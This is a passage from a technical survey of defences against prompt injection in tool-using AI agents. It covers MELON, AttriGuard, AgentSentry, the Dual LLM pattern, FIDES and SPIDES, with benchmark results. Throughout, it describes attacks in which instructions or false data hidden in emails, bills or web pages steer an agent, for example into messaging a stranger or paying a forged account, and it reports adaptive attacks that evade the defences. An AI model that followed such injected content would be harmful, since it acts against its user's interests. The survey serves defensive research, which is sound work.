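If the original run sends Ben his summary first, MELON compares a message to Ben with a cached message to the stranger. The two texts differ only in a name, so their similarity could be close to the 0.8 threshold. Zhu and colleagues give a similar example of a payment to a friend and a payment to a hacker, which MELON may confuse if the threshold is low. If the similarity stays below the threshold, Ben gets his summary and MELON uses the cache to catch the message to the stranger at the next step.

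Suppose all three emails are harmless. The masked re-run writes a summary and requests no tools, so the cache stays empty and Ana's message to Ben goes through. The tracker that joined all the labels in the context blocked this message. Ana's dentist appointment would also go through, even with the emails still in the context.

### MELON's results on AgentDojo

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo's 629 security cases, using four ways of phrasing the injected instruction. The table gives averages over the four phrasings, with no defence and with MELON.

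| Model | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% → 0.2% | 69.1% → 58.8% | 80.4% → 68.0% |
| o3-mini | 15.8% → 1.0% | 46.5% → 36.3% | 57.7% → 50.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% → 1.3% | 54.7% → 46.3% | 74.9% → 63.9% |

MELON stopped nearly all the attacks but lowered utility on every model. On GPT-4o, utility dropped furthest under the most successful attack phrasing, which imitated an important message from the user. MELON cut this attack's success rate from 51.0% without a defence to 0.95%, but utility under attack fell from 54.1% to 32.9% because stopping a run leaves the user's task unfinished. Repeating the user's request after every tool result, in addition to using MELON, recovered much of the lost utility.

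MELON was also tested with one part of its design changed at a time, using GPT-4o and the same phrasing. Comparing the model's full output instead of only its tool calls raised the attack success rate from 0.95% to 17.3%. Removing the cache raised it to 1.75%, and deleting the user's request without a replacement task raised it to 2.7%. Varying the threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 made little difference.

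### What "provable" covers

MELON's full title includes the word "provable". The proof is for an extended version that uses n masked re-runs, each with a different neutral task, such as checking grammar or translating. Each re-run gives a similarity score between 0 and 1, and the system raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold θ.

Zhu and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent scores is likely to stray from its expected value. If an attack has an expected score μ above θ, then

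P(missed attack) ≤ exp(−2n(μ − θ)²).

A similar bound holds for false alarms if harmless runs have an expected score below θ. With θ = 0.5, expected scores of 0.7 for attacks and 0.3 for harmless runs, and 100 re-runs, both bounds are exp(−8), or about 0.00034. (The paper gives 0.00018.)

The proof assumes that attacks score above the threshold, which is what a user would want proved. If an attacker finds a text with an expected score of 0.3, the same inequality implies that the system misses the attack with a probability of at least 0.9997. More re-runs make a miss more likely, because they reduce random variation but don't raise the expected score above the threshold.

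The bound is also weak for the version in the main experiments, which used one masked re-run per step. With n = 1 and the same example values, the probability of missing an attack could be as high as 0.92.

### Harmless instructions, and attacks without any

MELON raised false alarms on nine of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks with GPT-4o. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the bill includes an instruction to transfer the total to a specific account. In the masked re-run, the agent follows that instruction and requests the same transfer, so MELON stops the payment. In another, the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list on a web page.

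Zhu and colleagues argue that all nine are real security risks because the user told the agent to follow unverified instructions. This is fair for a to-do list that strangers can edit. But paying bills is a common task, and MELON blocks payment of a genuine bill as readily as a forged one. Ana would have the same problem if Ben had emailed her to ask for a summary.

Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 48 of them, the attacker achieved the goal through the model's written reply, such as a recommendation to make an expensive purchase, so there was no tool call to compare. In ten others, the original run used information already in its context while the masked re-run fetched it again, so the calls didn't match. In the remaining eight, the model made up information or called tools that didn't exist.

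An injection can also change the arguments of a call that the user did request. Suppose an email falsely claims that Ben has a new address. The email contains no instruction, so the masked re-run summarises the claim and calls no tool, while the original run sends Ana's summary to the wrong address. MELON can also miss an instruction that has an effect only when combined with the user's task, because the masked re-run doesn't have that task.

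*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) introduces 90 cases in which the attacker tampers with something the task already requires, such as an amount or a recipient. In one case, a buyer's evidence in a refund dispute gives the amount as $1,074.99, although the amount authorised in the order record is $899.99. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average across five models.

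The study didn't test MELON, but its results show why such attacks are hard to detect. Two defences that check each call against a plan or policy blocked at most 9.7% of the tampered calls, because the agent was using the tools it was supposed to use. A filter that strips suspicious text from tool results cut the success rate to 2.4% for text that stated the attacker's goal directly, but false claims about the current situation still succeeded 12.1% of the time.

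This weakness matters more as models improve. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo without added defences. Injected instructions succeeded in 0.2% of attempts, while injected false data succeeded in 49.1%. A newer model may already resist the fixed phrasings that MELON was built to catch but still accept a false address.

### AttriGuard weakens the data instead

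He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, keep the user's request in the second run and change the tool results. They want to know whether the model would still make a call if the emails could inform it but not direct it. They define the control effect of the tool results on a call c as

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c),

where p(c) is the probability of the call given the actual tool results, and p₀(c) is its probability given ideal results that contain the same facts without any commands. If removing the commands lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.009, the control effect is log 100 ≈ 4.6, which suggests that the commands caused the call. An effect near zero suggests that the user's request was enough.

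AttriGuard can only approximate this, because commercial models don't normally expose the probabilities and no one has a perfect way to separate facts from commands. Instead, it uses a second model to rewrite the tool results. This model first turns structured data that resembles a tool call into ordinary sentences, then puts direct orders in the third person, so that "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. An optional third step weakens claims that an action is necessary.

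The shadow run receives the rewritten results and an exact copy of the original run's earlier actions. Without this copy, the two runs could diverge over several steps for harmless reasons. A call passes if the shadow run requests the same function with the same arguments. If only the arguments differ, a judge model uses both versions and the user's task to decide whether the call still fits the task. AttriGuard can therefore accept a summary for Ben that the shadow run worded differently, but the decision then depends on another model's output.

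In Ana's hijacked run, the rewritten email only reports that the text contains a request to message a stranger. In the shadow run, the agent should follow Ana's request and write to Ben, and the judge should reject the stranger as a recipient. AttriGuard then returns an empty result with a warning and lets the agent continue with Ana's task. AttriGuard should also allow the bill payment that MELON stops, because the shadow run keeps both the user's request to pay and the account details.

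AttriGuard isn't designed to protect a user who hands a decision entirely to untrusted content, as with the to-do list, or to stop attacks that need no tool call. These exclusions removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 cases. On the remaining 882, AttriGuard stopped every attack in four sets of fixed phrasings on both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Benign utility rose from 57.6% to 67.4% on Gemini and fell from 59.8% to 54.4% on Llama.

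A variant that ran the agent directly on the rewritten results, without an original run, stopped all the attacks in a test with GPT-4.1-mini. Its benign utility was 61.8%, compared with 70.6% for the full system, because rewriting can lose details that the task needs. The label search by Siddiqui and colleagues gives a guarantee, but releasing the output of a run on rewritten results wouldn't, because those results still contain the attacker's text in a weaker form.

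### AgentSentry's four replays

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, vary both the request and the tool results. After a tool returns data, AgentSentry can replay the model's next step in four ways, without executing any of the calls:

| | Full tool results | Cleaned tool results |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | original | original, cleaned |
| Probe | masked | masked, cleaned |

The probe replaces the user's request with a question about whether the content contains anything meant to control the agent. If it does, the model quotes the passages responsible and gives the tool call they lead to. Ordinary code then deletes those passages to produce the cleaned results.

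Let a be the call the agent is about to make and m the call the probe produced. For each replay, p is 1 if the model requests exactly the call in brackets and 0 otherwise. With several replays of each kind, p would be the share that match. AgentSentry calculates four scores. The last column shows their values for Ana's hijacked run, assuming the original and masked replays request the same message to the stranger.

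| Comparison | What a score of 1 indicates | Ana's hijacked run |
|---|---|---|
| p_original(a) − p_masked(a) | The call depends on the user's request | 0 |
| p_masked(m) − p_masked,cleaned(m) | The deleted passages caused the probe's call | 1 |
| p_original,cleaned(a) − p_masked,cleaned(a) | The user's request still leads to the call after cleaning | 0 |
| p_original(a) − p_original,cleaned(a) | The deleted passages caused the agent's call | 1 |

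The first comparison is close to MELON's and the last is close to AttriGuard's. AgentSentry raises an immediate alarm when the second and fourth scores are both positive. It can also raise one if the scores shift towards the tool results over three successive steps, or if the agent requests a harmful call that an earlier probe produced. The third score is used only for later analysis.

After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned results. In one AgentDojo run, a user wanted to schedule lunch, and a calendar entry contained an instruction to read, forward and delete emails. With that instruction deleted, the model still made the agent's first two calls, to look up a contact and create the event, but did not make the third, to read unread emails. AgentSentry blocked the third call, and the agent finished booking lunch without accessing the emails.

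The check requires all arguments to match exactly, so a summary with one different word counts as a different call and raises an alarm. This may do little harm, because the agent can still send a summary based on the cleaned emails.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested AgentSentry on the newer version of AgentDojo, which has 949 security cases, using one of three families of attack in each case. No attack succeeded on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Qwen3-Max, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 0.39% for each model's attack success rate. AgentSentry intervened in two to five of the 97 harmless tasks.

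The defense keeps utility high largely by letting the agent continue after an alarm. In AgentDojo's office workspace, the agent completed 92.3% of user tasks under attack. A version that stopped at every alarm blocked the attacks equally well but completed only 55.4%.

AgentSentry did less well on longer tasks, where 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. In these tasks, the injected text had to persist through several steps, pass through the agent's memory or combine with text from other sources. Cleaning deletes only passages that the probe flags as attempts at control, so a false address that looks like an ordinary fact can remain.

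### Tests by other researchers

He and colleagues compared MELON with their own system, as did Zhang, Xu and colleagues. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) also tested it in *METAPI*, but did not propose a competing defence. They turned three benchmarks of ordinary agent tasks into injection benchmarks with 183 attacks in total: AppWorld for personal assistants, VitaBench for customer service and Terminal-Bench for command-line work. Their attacks adapted to the agent's responses, whereas the attacks in the AgentDojo results below used fixed phrasings.

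| Test | Model | Attack success rate, no defence → MELON | Benign utility, no defence → MELON |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0.3% | 57.6% → 54.4% |
| He and colleagues, AgentDojo | Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% → 10.5% | 59.8% → 54.4% |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 26.2% → 1.0% | 78.4% → 56.7% |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, AgentDojo | Qwen3-Max | 33.2% → 1.7% | 85.6% → 74.2% |
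| Wang and colleagues, AppWorld | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50.0% → 35.4% | 82.5% → 65.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, VitaBench | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45.9% → 25.9% | 96.0% → 88.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% → 26.7% | 82.2% → 66.7% |

On AgentDojo, MELON mostly blocked attacks that used fixed phrasings. The exception is Llama 3.3 70B, for which He and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 10.5%, compared with 1.3% in MELON's own paper. The two teams used different phrasings and different versions of the benchmark, so the higher rate isn't a direct failure to reproduce the result.

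MELON did much worse on the three METAPI benchmarks. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful once the agent requests the malicious call, even if the call never runs. This could put MELON at a disadvantage because it acts only after the request. On AppWorld, attacks that changed an action the task needed generally succeeded more often than those that added a new one, which fits the weakness described above.

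A smaller test points the same way. On newly written cases in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 20% with MELON. All the attack rates reported there are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 cases, so the difference may be a single case. This doesn't show that MELON increased attack success, but there is no sign that it helped.

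AttriGuard also did worse when Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested it on the full benchmark, including the kinds of case that He and colleagues had excluded. On average, 1.5% to 7.3% of attacks succeeded, and AttriGuard intervened in 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. CausalArmor, which relies on leave-one-out scores, let through 12% to 13% of attacks on average and intervened in about half or more of the harmless tasks.

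The results changed most under adaptive testing, in which the attacker knows the defence and can keep trying. He et al. allowed 200 attempts on each of 61 AgentDojo cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack success rate against MELON rose from 0% to 82.0%, and reached 90.2% with 500 attempts. The rate against AttriGuard was 6.6% with either limit. The successful attacks on AttriGuard all had a goal that could pass for a reasonable step in the user's task.

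Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran a separate adaptive test of AgentSentry, in which two of 19 attacks succeeded. In both, the attacker presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. The 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate is 1.3% to 33.1%, and the cases and attackers differed from those in the AttriGuard test, so the two results can't be used to tell which system is stronger. Each team also designed the adaptive test of its own defence.

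All three systems base their decisions on how a model responds to text that the attacker may have written. MELON's masked re-run reads that text directly, as do AttriGuard's rewriting model and AgentSentry's probe. He et al. acknowledge that AttriGuard is not provably robust, because the model that plans the agent's actions still reads the untrusted data.

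## Replacing untrusted data with variables

MELON, AttriGuard and AgentSentry let the planner read the emails, then try to detect whether one of them took control of it. Variable-based tracking keeps the emails out of the planner's context. The surrounding code stores the text under a name, such as `#read_emails_0`, and the planner uses that name to specify where the text should go. Because ordinary code controls what enters the planner's context, there is no need to estimate what influenced the planner.

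The drawback is that the planner can't see the untrusted data. It can forward an email or have another model summarise it, but it can't base its next step on the email's contents.

### The Dual LLM pattern

The idea of replacing untrusted data with variables comes from a blog post, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed dividing an assistant into two models and a controller. The privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller is ordinary software that runs the tools, stores the results and passes text to the models.

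Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model requests the email and names the result `$VAR1`. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name without showing it to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`, so the controller puts the email into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model writes a reply containing the name `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the summary on the user's screen.

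Willison allowed one exception, for a quarantined model that only sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the output is one of those categories and then pass it to the privileged model.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An email containing injected instructions could also make the summary deceptive, for example by adding a request that the user paste private data into a website.

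The pattern has no labels, so the controller has no record of who may read a variable. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a plan in which the quarantined model drafts a reply to an email. An injection makes the model quote the user's notes in the draft, and the plan then sends them out. The attacker corrupted a value in a tool call that was already in the plan, without adding any calls. Willison later described a flaw in his pattern and credited CaMeL with addressing it. CaMeL is a Google DeepMind system that writes the whole plan as code in advance.

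### How FIDES hides and restores data

FIDES, the planner by Costa and colleagues, combines variables with the labels and joins described earlier. It hides data in a variable only when the data would make the context's label more restrictive. Trusted, public results stay visible, so the planner loses no more information than necessary.

In simplified form, the planner works like this:

```
when a tool returns value v with label l:
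    append HIDE(v, l) to the conversation
    ask the model for the next step

HIDE(v, l):
    if l is not at or below the context label:
        x = new variable name
        memory[x] = (v, l)
        return x
    if v is a list or a record:
        return v with HIDE applied to each part
    return v

when the model requests tool f with arguments:
    replace each variable name with memory[name]    # EXPAND
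    check the policy on the label of the call
        and the label of each argument
    run f
```

`HIDE` processes each part of a structured result separately. If a calendar entry has a trusted date and an untrusted description, the model receives the date and a variable name in place of the description. Because `HIDE` stores every part whose label is more restrictive than the context's in memory, the context's label stays the same after the tool returns.

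`EXPAND` restores the real value and its original label just before the tool runs. An argument can therefore be untrusted while the call itself is trusted, which is not possible in the basic planner.

FIDES also gives the planner two tools for working with variables. `query_llm` sends a question and one or more variables to a quarantined model, then stores the answer in a new variable whose label is the join of the context's label and the labels of the variables used. `inspect` shows the planner what a variable contains, but joins the variable's label into the context's label, which can restrict every later call.

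### Why Ana's message can now be sent

Ana again asks for a summary of her three newest emails and wants it sent to Ben. In this example, the mail tool gives the whole list one label.

1. The context has the label (T, everyone), and the model requests `read_emails(number=3)`.
2. The emails arrive with the label (U, {Ana, Ben}). This is more restrictive than the context's label, so FIDES stores them as `#read_emails_0` and shows the model only that name.
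3. The model requests `query_llm` with an instruction to summarise `#read_emails_0`. The quarantined model writes the summary, which FIDES stores as `#query_llm_0` with the label (U, {Ana, Ben}).
4. The model requests `send_message(to="Ben", message=#query_llm_0)`. FIDES expands the variable and checks the labels.

| Part of the last call | Label with the basic planner | Label with FIDES |
|---|---|---|
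| Choice of tool | (U, {Ana, Ben}) | (T, everyone) |
| Recipient | (U, {Ana, Ben}) | (T, everyone) |
| Message text | (U, {Ana, Ben}) | (U, {Ana, Ben}) |

The labels in the last column match what each part depends on. A policy that requires a trusted call and a trusted recipient, but accepts untrusted text that Ben may read, now lets the message through. The strict policy, which requires every argument to be trusted, would still block it. Hiding the emails therefore helps Ana only if the policy sets different requirements for different arguments.

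If the second email contains an injection, it can influence only the quarantined model, which can't call tools or change the recipient. The injection can still spoil the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty one.

Ana's dentist appointment also goes through, because the emails never entered the context and so the context's label is still trusted. Label creep starts again only if the planner inspects a variable.

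### Answers too short to carry an instruction

For some tasks, the planner needs some information about the hidden text. `query_llm` can limit this information by restricting the form of the answer. The planner specifies an output type, and constrained decoding enforces it by preventing the model from generating any token that would break the format.

Costa and colleagues order the types by how much information they can carry:

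bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits, while a string can carry any amount. FIDES adds the type to the security label, so a yes-or-no answer about a public web page is labeled ((U, L), bool), and a free-text answer is labeled ((U, L), string). A policy can then allow a consequential action to depend on the yes-or-no answer but not on the free text. Allowing this is a form of endorsement, since the answer came from untrusted data.

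The argument for endorsing one bit is that an attacker can't fit an instruction into it. The attacker can flip the answer, but the planner has already fixed what "yes" and "no" mean. With an enumeration, the attacker can pick any option listed. If the options are to schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward an email, the policy has to be safe whichever one the attacker picks.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built three agents on the same principle. Their quarantined model may return only integers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list:

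- A shopping agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. It then takes the median of each.
- A scheduling agent receives a list of the time slots that the other person suggested, chosen from predefined slots. The description of the meeting stays in a variable.
- A bug-fixing agent receives file numbers, line numbers and a bug category instead of the bug report.

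Injected instructions no longer worked against any of the three. But Jacob and colleagues excluded misleading data from their threat model, so a dishonest review that earns a score of 10 doesn't count as an attack.

They also cap the length of lists, because a long enough list of harmless values could encode a hidden message. FIDES's type labels have no such cap. The join of ten yes-or-no labels is still a yes-or-no label, although ten answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. A policy that accepts single bits would need to keep a separate count of them.

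*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent read untrusted data in a disposable side branch, which must return its answer in a required format. A hijacked branch can still return a false value that fits the format, so *APPA* treats trusting such a value as an explicit decision by whoever configures the system.

### Tasks that depend on hidden data

Costa and colleagues use a simple distinction to describe what a planner can do without looking. A task is data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final reply solve it whatever the data turn out to be, with variables standing in for the contents. Otherwise it is data-dependent. If D is the set of possible states of the data and S(d) is the set of sequences that solve the task in state d, the task is data-independent when

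⋂ { S(d) | d ∈ D } ≠ ∅.

Forwarding three emails to Ben is data-independent because the same two calls work for any mailbox. Summarising the emails first is also data-independent, but it requires the quarantined model.

Now suppose Ana asks the agent to check her three newest emails for a meeting request and to create a calendar event if it finds one. A correct run calls `set_event` if one of the emails contains a request and doesn't call it otherwise. No sequence of calls is correct in both cases, so the intersection is empty, and a planner that sees only variable names can't determine which sequence to choose.

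FIDES can handle this task with a restricted question:

1. The planner requests the emails, and FIDES hides them.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether any email requests a meeting, with a yes-or-no output.
3. The planner inspects the answer, which is "yes".
4. The planner asks the quarantined model for the details of the meeting and gets them in a new variable.
5. The planner calls `set_event` with that variable.

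After the third step, the context contains an untrusted bit. A policy that requires a fully trusted context blocks the event, so the run succeeds only if the policy endorses yes-or-no answers. Under such a policy, any stranger who writes "Can we meet on Friday?" can put an event in Ana's calendar and choose its details. Ana may accept this, since she asked the agent to act on such requests, but she would probably not accept the same rule for payments.

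*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a plan that sends the number 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. A tracker that follows only data would miss this implicit flow, so inspecting the answer must raise the context's label. In FIDES, the call that sends the number inherits the label of the inspected answer. Endorsing the bit deliberately removes this protection.

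Restricted answers don't help when Ana asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The planner can't list every possible task in advance, so it has to read the items. Reading them makes the context untrusted, and the policy then blocks every consequential item.

### How the AgentDojo test was set up

In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o and o1, which are now several generations old, and averaged the results over five runs. The attacker knew the names of the agent's tools and wrote injected text that specified which ones to call.

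The FIDES paper compares FIDES with the basic planner and with a plain variable-passing planner, which can neither inspect variables nor query a quarantined model. The comparison also includes a defence called Tool Filter, which prompts the model at the start to discard all tools the task doesn't need.

The tested version of FIDES was simpler than the full design. It hid data based only on integrity labels, not confidentiality labels. It also didn't use constrained decoding, so the results don't show how well endorsed yes-or-no answers work.

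The policies depended on the tool:

- Payments, bookings, deletions and password changes required a trusted call, whatever the labels of the arguments.
- Emails, messages and new calendar events were allowed if the recipients could read the content and it contained no untrusted link. If this check failed, a trusted call was enough.
- Adding people to an existing calendar event required both a trusted call and permitted readers.

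Ignoring the labels of the arguments makes more tasks possible but also allows some harmful actions. If Ana asks the agent to pay a bill, it may send the money to an account number that the quarantined model copied from a forged bill. The rule for messages would also allow the reply that quotes private notes, because the planner selected the reply action before it processed any untrusted data.

### Attacks on FIDES

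With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner, 21 against FIDES, 20 against Tool Filter and none against the variable-passing planner. Some succeeded against FIDES because its planner could inspect an untrusted email and then follow instructions in it. With policy checks, Costa and colleagues counted no real successes against any planner they tested.

These counts reflect a manual review. AgentDojo's code recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with policy checks and 14 on the variable-passing planner. The reviewers removed attacks that the policy had stopped. They also removed cases where the policy permitted the attacker's action, such as creating a calendar event without participants, and cases where the injection changed only the text of a reply, for example to recommend a particular destination.

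These exclusions fit what the policies were meant to prevent, but Ana might consider an attacker's event in her calendar a successful attack. The zero means that no injection in the benchmark caused the agent to take an action the policy forbade.

### How many tasks FIDES completed

The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed when nobody attacked.

| Model | Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
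|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| | Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| | FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| | FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1 | Basic, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| | Basic, with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| | FIDES, no checks | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 |
| | FIDES, with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

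With GPT-4o, policy checks halved the basic planner's score in the workspace suite but lowered FIDES's score by only 4.5 percentage points. When both used checks, FIDES's average score across the four suites was 8 points higher than the basic planner's with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1.

Travel tasks are the exception, because FIDES with GPT-4o completed only 41% of them with checks, while the basic planner completed 73%. Many of these tasks end in a message or a calendar event, which the policy allows in an untrusted context as long as every recipient is permitted to read the data. Under the same rule, even the basic planner could have sent Ana's summary, because Ben may read all three emails. Hiding the data therefore helped FIDES little here, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, the gap shrank to seven percentage points.

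Using variables also lowered the score less with the stronger model. With the checks switched off, FIDES scored 23.7 points below the basic planner with GPT-4o and 6.3 points below it with o1.

Costa and colleagues classified every task by hand, which gives a rough idea of how much FIDES could have achieved:

| Share of tasks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-independent | 47.5% | 0% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
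| Data-independent with a quarantined model | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 38.1% |
| Data-dependent | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

In the banking and Slack suites, 56–57% of tasks are data-independent, and FIDES with o1 completed about that many. The completed tasks weren't necessarily the data-independent ones, but better use of variables probably couldn't raise the completion rate much in either suite. In workspace and travel, at least 90% of tasks are data-independent, so the model failed on many tasks that the design allows.

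### Why tasks failed, and why some succeeded

In most failures with GPT-4o, the policy worked as intended. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to change a scheduled payment. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the change. A hidden instruction would do the most damage in such tasks, but people also want them done.

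Other failures were mistakes by the model. GPT-4o mixed up variable names or called tools it didn't need. In one Slack task, it requested a list of channels although the user had already named the right one, and this made the context untrusted. In a workspace task, the agent had to find a password reset link but couldn't distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones, so it returned the wrong link.

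Some of the successes are doubtful too, because GPT-4o's travel scores probably include many lucky guesses. None of the travel tasks should be possible without a quarantined model, yet the plain variable-passing planner completed 44% of them with GPT-4o and policy checks. Costa and colleagues found that it sometimes guessed, for example by recommending a highly rated hotel without seeing any ratings. With o1, the same planner completed only 4%.

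In a data-dependent banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the planner the trusted amounts and dates but hid the descriptions. The trusted fields happened to be enough for the planner, which judged one transaction suspicious by its amount and changed the password without reading any description.

### Planners that know the policy

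FIDES's planner doesn't know the policy. It may inspect a variable out of convenience and learn only later that the next call is now forbidden. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built a planner called PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES to avoid this. They kept the label checks and changed what the planner knows:

- The tool descriptions state which policy applies to each tool, and the planner knows the current label of its context.
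- Before inspecting a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it intends to make afterwards.
- The planner can ask the user to endorse a variable. If the user agrees, the contents become trusted and the planner can read them without restricting later calls.

Endorsement helps with the to-do list that FIDES couldn't handle. If an email contains ten tasks and each requires a consequential call, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten calls. But if the user overlooks an injection in that email, the planner reads it in a context that still counts as trusted, and the policy won't stop the calls that follow. PRUDENTIA doesn't offer this one-time approval for confidential data, because whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on the particular call.

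Kolluri and colleagues compared the planners on AgentDojo by how many tasks they completed without human approval. They also counted the approvals needed across all completed tasks, assuming the user approves every legitimate request.

| Model | Completed without approval: basic with labels | FIDES | PRUDENTIA | Approvals needed: FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 50.3% | 42.5% | 7.8 | 23.8 |
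| o3-mini | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 53.2% | 59.4% | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% | 41.3 | 7.3 |

The additional instructions hurt performance with GPT-4o. With the three reasoning models, PRUDENTIA completed more tasks than FIDES, and the advantage was largest with GPT-5. Switching FIDES from GPT-4o to GPT-5 raised its score by less than seven points, while telling GPT-5 about the policy added more than 15. Much of the performance FIDES lost to its policies was therefore avoidable, but a better model alone didn't recover it.

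PRUDENTIA completed 79.5% of the tasks with GPT-5 when the user could approve one call per task, while the basic planner completed 72.3% with unlimited approvals. These figures depend on the user reading each request carefully. Willison warned in his original post that people who see too many requests learn to click "OK" without thinking, which is a reason to prefer planners that ask rarely.

### Hiding parts of a web page

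Unlike an email tool, which returns separate fields, a web page mixes the owner's text with reviews, comments and advertisements. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev et al., 2026) replaces the untrusted regions with placeholders before the agent sees the page. The agent can still see the layout and the buttons. To get information about a hidden region, it queries a quarantined model, which can return only a number, a date, a yes-or-no value or a choice from a list.

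They tested the method on ten purpose-built websites with ten tasks each, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Masking didn't reduce the number of tasks completed, even for the half of tasks that required information from hidden regions. Models have evidently become better at working with placeholders since GPT-4o, although the tasks differed from AgentDojo's. In a separate test with injected instructions, no attack succeeded.

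However, the restricted answers go straight into the agent's context, with no label check afterwards. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests how an attacker can exploit this. Its benchmark has 28 linked websites, 56 harmless tasks and 56 attacks, some of which supply false data instead of instructions. The tests assume the worst case, in which the attacker chooses a model's output whenever it reads attacker-controlled text.

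Under this assumption, 4.6% to 6.8% of the attacks succeeded against content masking, because a false number or choice steered the agent's next action. When Zverev and colleagues changed the method to keep the quarantined model's answers hidden in variables, none of the attacks succeeded. This supports Kravchenko and colleagues' warning that a restricted format limits what attackers can say but doesn't make what they say safe to act on.

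SPIDES brings FIDES's design to web browsers. It hides part of a page from the agent if that part is untrusted and the agent's context is still trusted, or if someone allowed to read the context isn't allowed to read that part. On a shop page, for example, it hides a customer's review and the user's saved card number. If the agent inspects the card number, only the user and the shop are allowed to read the context from then on, and the review stays hidden.

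SPIDES is stricter than the tested version of FIDES in that it requires trusted arguments as well as a trusted context before a click or another consequential action on a trusted site. Text drafted by a quarantined model may go only to sites permitted to read everything the text draws on, so the reply that quotes private notes would need the user's approval.

SPIDES stopped all the attacks and completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the harmless tasks with five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, again from an ideal user who never approves an unsafe request. With two of the five models, it completed more tasks than an agent without a defence. One reason is that the providers' safety filters sometimes blocked documents containing passwords, which SPIDES hid from the main model.

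Website owners have to supply the labels. Zverev and colleagues had complete and correct labels in their benchmark, but ordinary websites don't provide them yet.

### FIDES in Microsoft's products

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a library for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the library hides untrusted tool results by default and sends them to a quarantined model when the agent needs a summary. Developers can turn off the hiding and rely on the policy checks alone, which makes the agent easier to debug but lets the main model read the attacker's text.

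The library treats any tool without labels as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label a mail tool, the emails go directly into the planner's context and the policy checks treat them as trusted. Microsoft has asked developers whether to reverse this default.

GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, also has an experimental version, but it uses a single label for the whole context and natively enforces policies only for selected GitHub tools. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* lists finer labels, constrained decoding and policy-aware planners as future work.

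## Writing the whole plan before reading untrusted data

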